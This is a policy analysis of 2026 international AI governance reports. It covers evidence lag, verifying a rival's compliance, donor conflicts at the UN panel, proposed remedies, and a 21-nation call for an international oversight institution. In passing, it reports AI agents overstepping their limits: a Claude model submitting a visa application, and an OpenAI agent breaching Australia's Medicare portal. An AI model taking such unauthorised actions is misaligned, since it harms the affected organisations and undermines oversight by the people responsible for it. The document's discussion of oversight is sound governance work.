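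The reports are less useful for judging which rules work. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the panel for dwelling on the inadequacy of existing governance instead of building on instruments already in operation, such as the EU AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. This criticism of the panel's emphasis is reasonable, but in July there was little evidence to report on how well such rules work. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August, and California's law was six months old. The panel itself lists the practical effectiveness of governance tools as a gap in the evidence.

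Legislators also get little help in turning findings into rules. At the February session, Bengio suggested adding a set of policy options to the Safety Report, describing the likely consequences of each without recommending any. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a former White House science official, also saw a gap between the evidence and legislation. Policy options would probably go out of date more slowly than test scores, and they would help most in countries whose ministries have no AI specialists.

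At the same session, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, used aviation to explain why such countries care. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she said, but it has to worry about how aircraft are built and maintained because millions of people pass through its airport. She also warned that badly targeted rules can give citizens a false promise of protection. In aviation, authorities in the countries that build aircraft inspect the manufacturers, and other countries can draw on that work. No authority does the equivalent for frontier models, so Singapore has to work from published evidence.

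### A rival's capability and compliance

Suppose two states agree to limit the length of the tasks their models can complete, and each can tolerate an error of 25% in its estimate of the other's best model. If time horizons double every *d* months, the evidence is too old after

*d* × log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32 *d* months.

For the UN panel's range of four to seven months, that is 39 to 69 days. The newest evidence in the 2026 Safety Report was 65 days old at publication. The UN panel's Preliminary Report had a drafting lag of at most 30 days, so it would have been usable for between one and six weeks.

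States could not use the reports to verify that a rival is complying with a limit on AI models, even if the reports had no delay. Verification requires knowing which models the rival's companies are training and using internally, and that information is not public. Published research can reveal a breach if someone discloses it, but it cannot show that no forbidden model exists. The UN panel's mandate also excludes military AI, which is probably what rivals worry about most.

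Published results give a lower bound on a country's AI capabilities. If an American company sells a model that can find flaws in major operating systems, Chinese officials know that American capability is at least that high. They can use this to decide how much to worry, but it gives them no reason to trust an American promise. American testers can download and run DeepSeek's open models, so they hardly need a report on those models.

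### What different governments already know

A sceptic can argue that the reports do almost nothing for relations between rivals. The United States has its own testers and is home to most of the leading developers. It can also order companies to act. In June 2026, according to Rudaw, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own non-American staff, away from its newest models, and Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. China has its own frontier developers and can read every paper and system card the reports draw on. Most of what each side doesn't know about the other is secret, so a report based on public sources can't include it.

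Governments know less than the sceptic claims, though the sceptic is right about judging a rival. The US State Department did not learn until October that a Claude model had submitted a visa application in May, although Anthropic is an American company. Britain lost early access to some models for a time despite having its own testing institute. A government with a developer nearby can question it, but still has to know what to ask.

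Private knowledge is also hard to use in a negotiation. American officials who learn something from a confidential test can't show Chinese officials how they know it. Both sides can quote a public report, and each knows the other has read it. This helps little, though, if one side rejects the institution behind the report. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, telling the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and notes that China took the opposite position.

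So far Washington and Beijing have preferred to deal with each other directly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a new dialogue to cover testing methods and warnings about serious incidents. A fuller version of the same story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), reports that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two governments could use this channel to warn each other within hours, which is faster than any report can be published. But the channel will not help other governments, and scientists cannot cite a private warning.

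The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to most other countries. An analysis from Fudan University in China, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), cites a UN count of 118 countries that have taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. It concludes that the panel's work can ease this imbalance "to a certain extent" by letting more countries argue from the same evidence. Euronews (2026) reported that when the General Assembly appointed the panel, Guterres promised it would let all states take part "on an equal footing" regardless of their technology.

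That promise is too strong given the delay, but states are clearly interested in a common baseline. At this year's General Assembly, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas five delegations mentioned it four years ago.

### Company evidence and interested donors

Some critics consider the reports' dependence on companies and donors a worse defect than their age, and they have a good argument. Readers who know the date of a test can roughly allow for progress since then, but if they suspect a bias, they usually can't tell how large it is or even which way it runs. For example, investors in an AI company might like a report that makes its models look powerful, but the same report could bring regulations that cost them money.

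A week after the Preliminary Report came out, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but bases its claims about capabilities largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel names its donors but doesn't give the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and help in kind. It also publishes no declarations of its members' interests, although the members have to disclose conflicts to the UN. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture and that they don't doubt the members' integrity.

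Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. One of the two Chinese members, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud.

On 25 September, four days after the panel issued its first brief, Ahmed reported in the British outlet Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. That acknowledgement gives governments an easy reason to reject findings they dislike, even though it doesn't prove that anyone changed the text to please a donor. This matters more for the panel than for an ordinary research group, because the panel's main product is a text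 that rival governments can accept.

*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post by the blogger flyingpenguin, gives an example of dependence on companies. The panel's box on dangerous hacking skills bases its claims about Claude Mythos Preview on two Anthropic pages and a post by Mozilla, which had access to the model as an Anthropic partner. The blogger calls this a closed circle with the record frozen at 7 April. That is slightly unfair, since Mozilla's post is from May and concerns repairs to Firefox, whose code anyone can inspect. But none of the three sources came from a disinterested tester.

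Waiting would not have helped much, because academics could not buy access to the model. That lack of access caused both the delay and the dependence on the developer's claims. For models that are on sale, the panel could often replace a developer's claim with a preprint by waiting about two months.

Better disclosure rules would be quick to introduce and would require nothing from AI companies. Tucker and colleagues describe three existing arrangements. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and a standing IPCC committee reviews confidential forms. They favour the most open of these, along with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money goes to a particular report.

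The panel's administration is also disputed. Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations article that member states did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run it, and sought support from a wider group of UN bodies. Tucker and colleagues report that the secretariat is in that office anyway, and they want a firewall because the office has its own policy goals. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed a grant from the Omidyar Network, which is related to one of the panel's donors. Ties to the same few funders are evidently hard to avoid, which is a good reason to publish them in detail.

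### Speed and agreement among rival experts

Oweke compares the panel's yearly schedule with the IPCC's assessment cycle of six to seven years and the three-year cycle of the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart. The panel's thematic briefs receive even less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel is still working out many of its procedures because the governments that created it could not agree on them. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed this.

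Fudan University's analysis praises the "high degree of scientific consensus" that experts from different countries reached in just four months. Tucker and colleagues criticize the same agreement because they think the panel smoothed over its disagreements, leaving only a note that "no member endorses every point". Both views could be right, since experts can agree more quickly when the wording is vague.

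For rival states, that general note is the least helpful way to record dissent, because it doesn't show which findings both sides support. Negotiators need to know, for example, whether American and Chinese experts both believe that current methods cannot reliably control autonomous agents. If they do, negotiators can start from that agreement. The panel could vote on each main finding and print the result with a short statement from the minority. This would take days rather than the months needed to agree on every word.

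Some governments might punish members for voting in ways they dislike. Reporting only anonymous totals would protect those members, but would also hide whether experts from rival states agreed. A reasonable compromise is to take the time to reach agreement on findings that last, such as definitions and kinds of risk, and to publish test scores quickly under the name of whoever measured them. An Epoch AI score, for example, doesn't need a Chinese scientist's endorsement if it is published with its date, method and source.

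### What each remedy would shorten

Reformers have proposed many ways to make the reports more current. Some would shorten a stage of the delay, while others would only help readers allow for it.

| Remedy | Stage it would shorten | What companies would have to do | What host states would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated claims with expiry conditions | None, but it warns readers | Nothing new | Nothing |
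| Updates triggered by events | Wait until the cut-off and time since publication | Report incidents promptly in a common form | Share what regulators receive |
| Forecasts | None, but they estimate what has changed | Publish dated scores, including for internal models | Nothing |
| A shared store of test results | Study lag | Give evaluators early access | Let their institutes publish |
| Confidential access for panel members | Wait for public release and study lag | Show internal models to outsiders | Admit foreign nationals |
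| An international body with inspection powers | Wait for public release and for disclosure of incidents | Accept inspection | Accept inspection of their own companies |

Expiry conditions would be the easiest to introduce. The Safety Report could attach one to each statement likely to go out of date, much as Iacono proposes for studies. For example, the statement that AI could not solve mathematics problems requiring novel insight might have included the words "withdraw this if a model proves a well-known open conjecture". An official reading it in September would have known to discard it. One or two staff would have to check the conditions every month or so and mark expired claims online, but they wouldn't need anyone's permission.

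Updates triggered by events would remove the wait for the next scheduled report, but someone would need to define those events in advance so that the writers could not ignore an incident that embarrassed a donor or a powerful government. A useful trigger might be any break-in by an AI agent that affects another organisation. The first update could be a single page listing the known facts and who supplied them, followed later by a full brief. Updates would still depend on the developer noticing the incident and admitting to it.

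Forecasts can give a government some idea of what has happened since the cut-off, but their record is mixed. The Safety Report's FrontierMath forecast for 2030 was far too cautious, while Epoch AI's September projection held up. One success over a few months is weak evidence, but it makes sense to prefer short projections from recent data to guesses about the next decade. A rival can also reject a forecast more easily than a measurement, so forecasts are better suited to domestic planning than to treaty talks.

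The most developed proposal is a public repository of test results. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, according to the Dutch government's published text. They agreed to create the repository and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Both international reports could cite these findings, which could arrive two to four weeks after a model's release, judging by the British institute's best work.

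The signatories include Britain, France, Japan, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The companies promised to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer that gives testers little access today could keep doing so. Much would also depend on who decides whether a finding is sensitive. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* proposes strengthening the international network of testing institutes and linking it to the UN's work, which would at least give the reports a regular way to receive the results.

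Confidential access would shorten the delay much more, because panel members could learn about a model while its developer was still testing it, but it would be extremely hard to arrange. The panel has members from China, Russia and Iran, and Washington's June order shut out even Anthropic's foreign staff. Members employed by Google or Microsoft would see a competitor's secrets. The panel would also have to ask governments to believe conclusions without being able to show them the evidence, which would be difficult while its independence is in dispute.

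The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a milder version before the panel existed. An advisory council of large and small companies would keep the experts informed about new risks and trends, and a second council would represent civil society. This might alert the panel to a development weeks or months earlier. But companies would choose what to mention, so the panel would depend more on them unless it could check what they said.

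### The September call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the President of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By the next day, the number of countries had risen to 21 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents.

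The leaders' most ambitious request was for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The text is more cautious than the news coverage, which tended to describe it as a proposal for a watchdog. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors into companies, or only publishing methods for others to use. The leaders did not say which models the institution would examine, who would pay for it or what would happen to a state that refused.

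Only an institution with inspectors would help with the third use in the table. It would need to know about internal models, since waiting for public release would add a delay of between five weeks and six months, judging by the dated cases. It would also need current tests; otherwise, it might convene states about a threshold that a model had crossed long before. Companies would have to let outsiders examine their most valuable property, and host states would have to force reluctant companies to cooperate.

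The United States and China, which together host about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, did not sign. Without them, the institution could set standards and collect incident reports, but it would have few frontier developers to inspect.

Leading companies have been somewhat more receptive than Washington. The proposal resembles one from Anthropic, according to *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026), and Amodei told the Security Council that states need systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying claims about them. OpenAI promoted a US-led rulebook, according to *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026). American leadership would make it easier to access American companies, but China would have little reason to trust the results.

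The signatories can start sharing incident reports without either country. Australia's prime minister, one of the signatories, revealed the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare portal two days after the call came out. When an agent enters a government's systems, that government has its own records and can publish them without asking the US government or the developer. If the 21 countries published such records in a common format, the UN panel would have evidence that no AI company controls.
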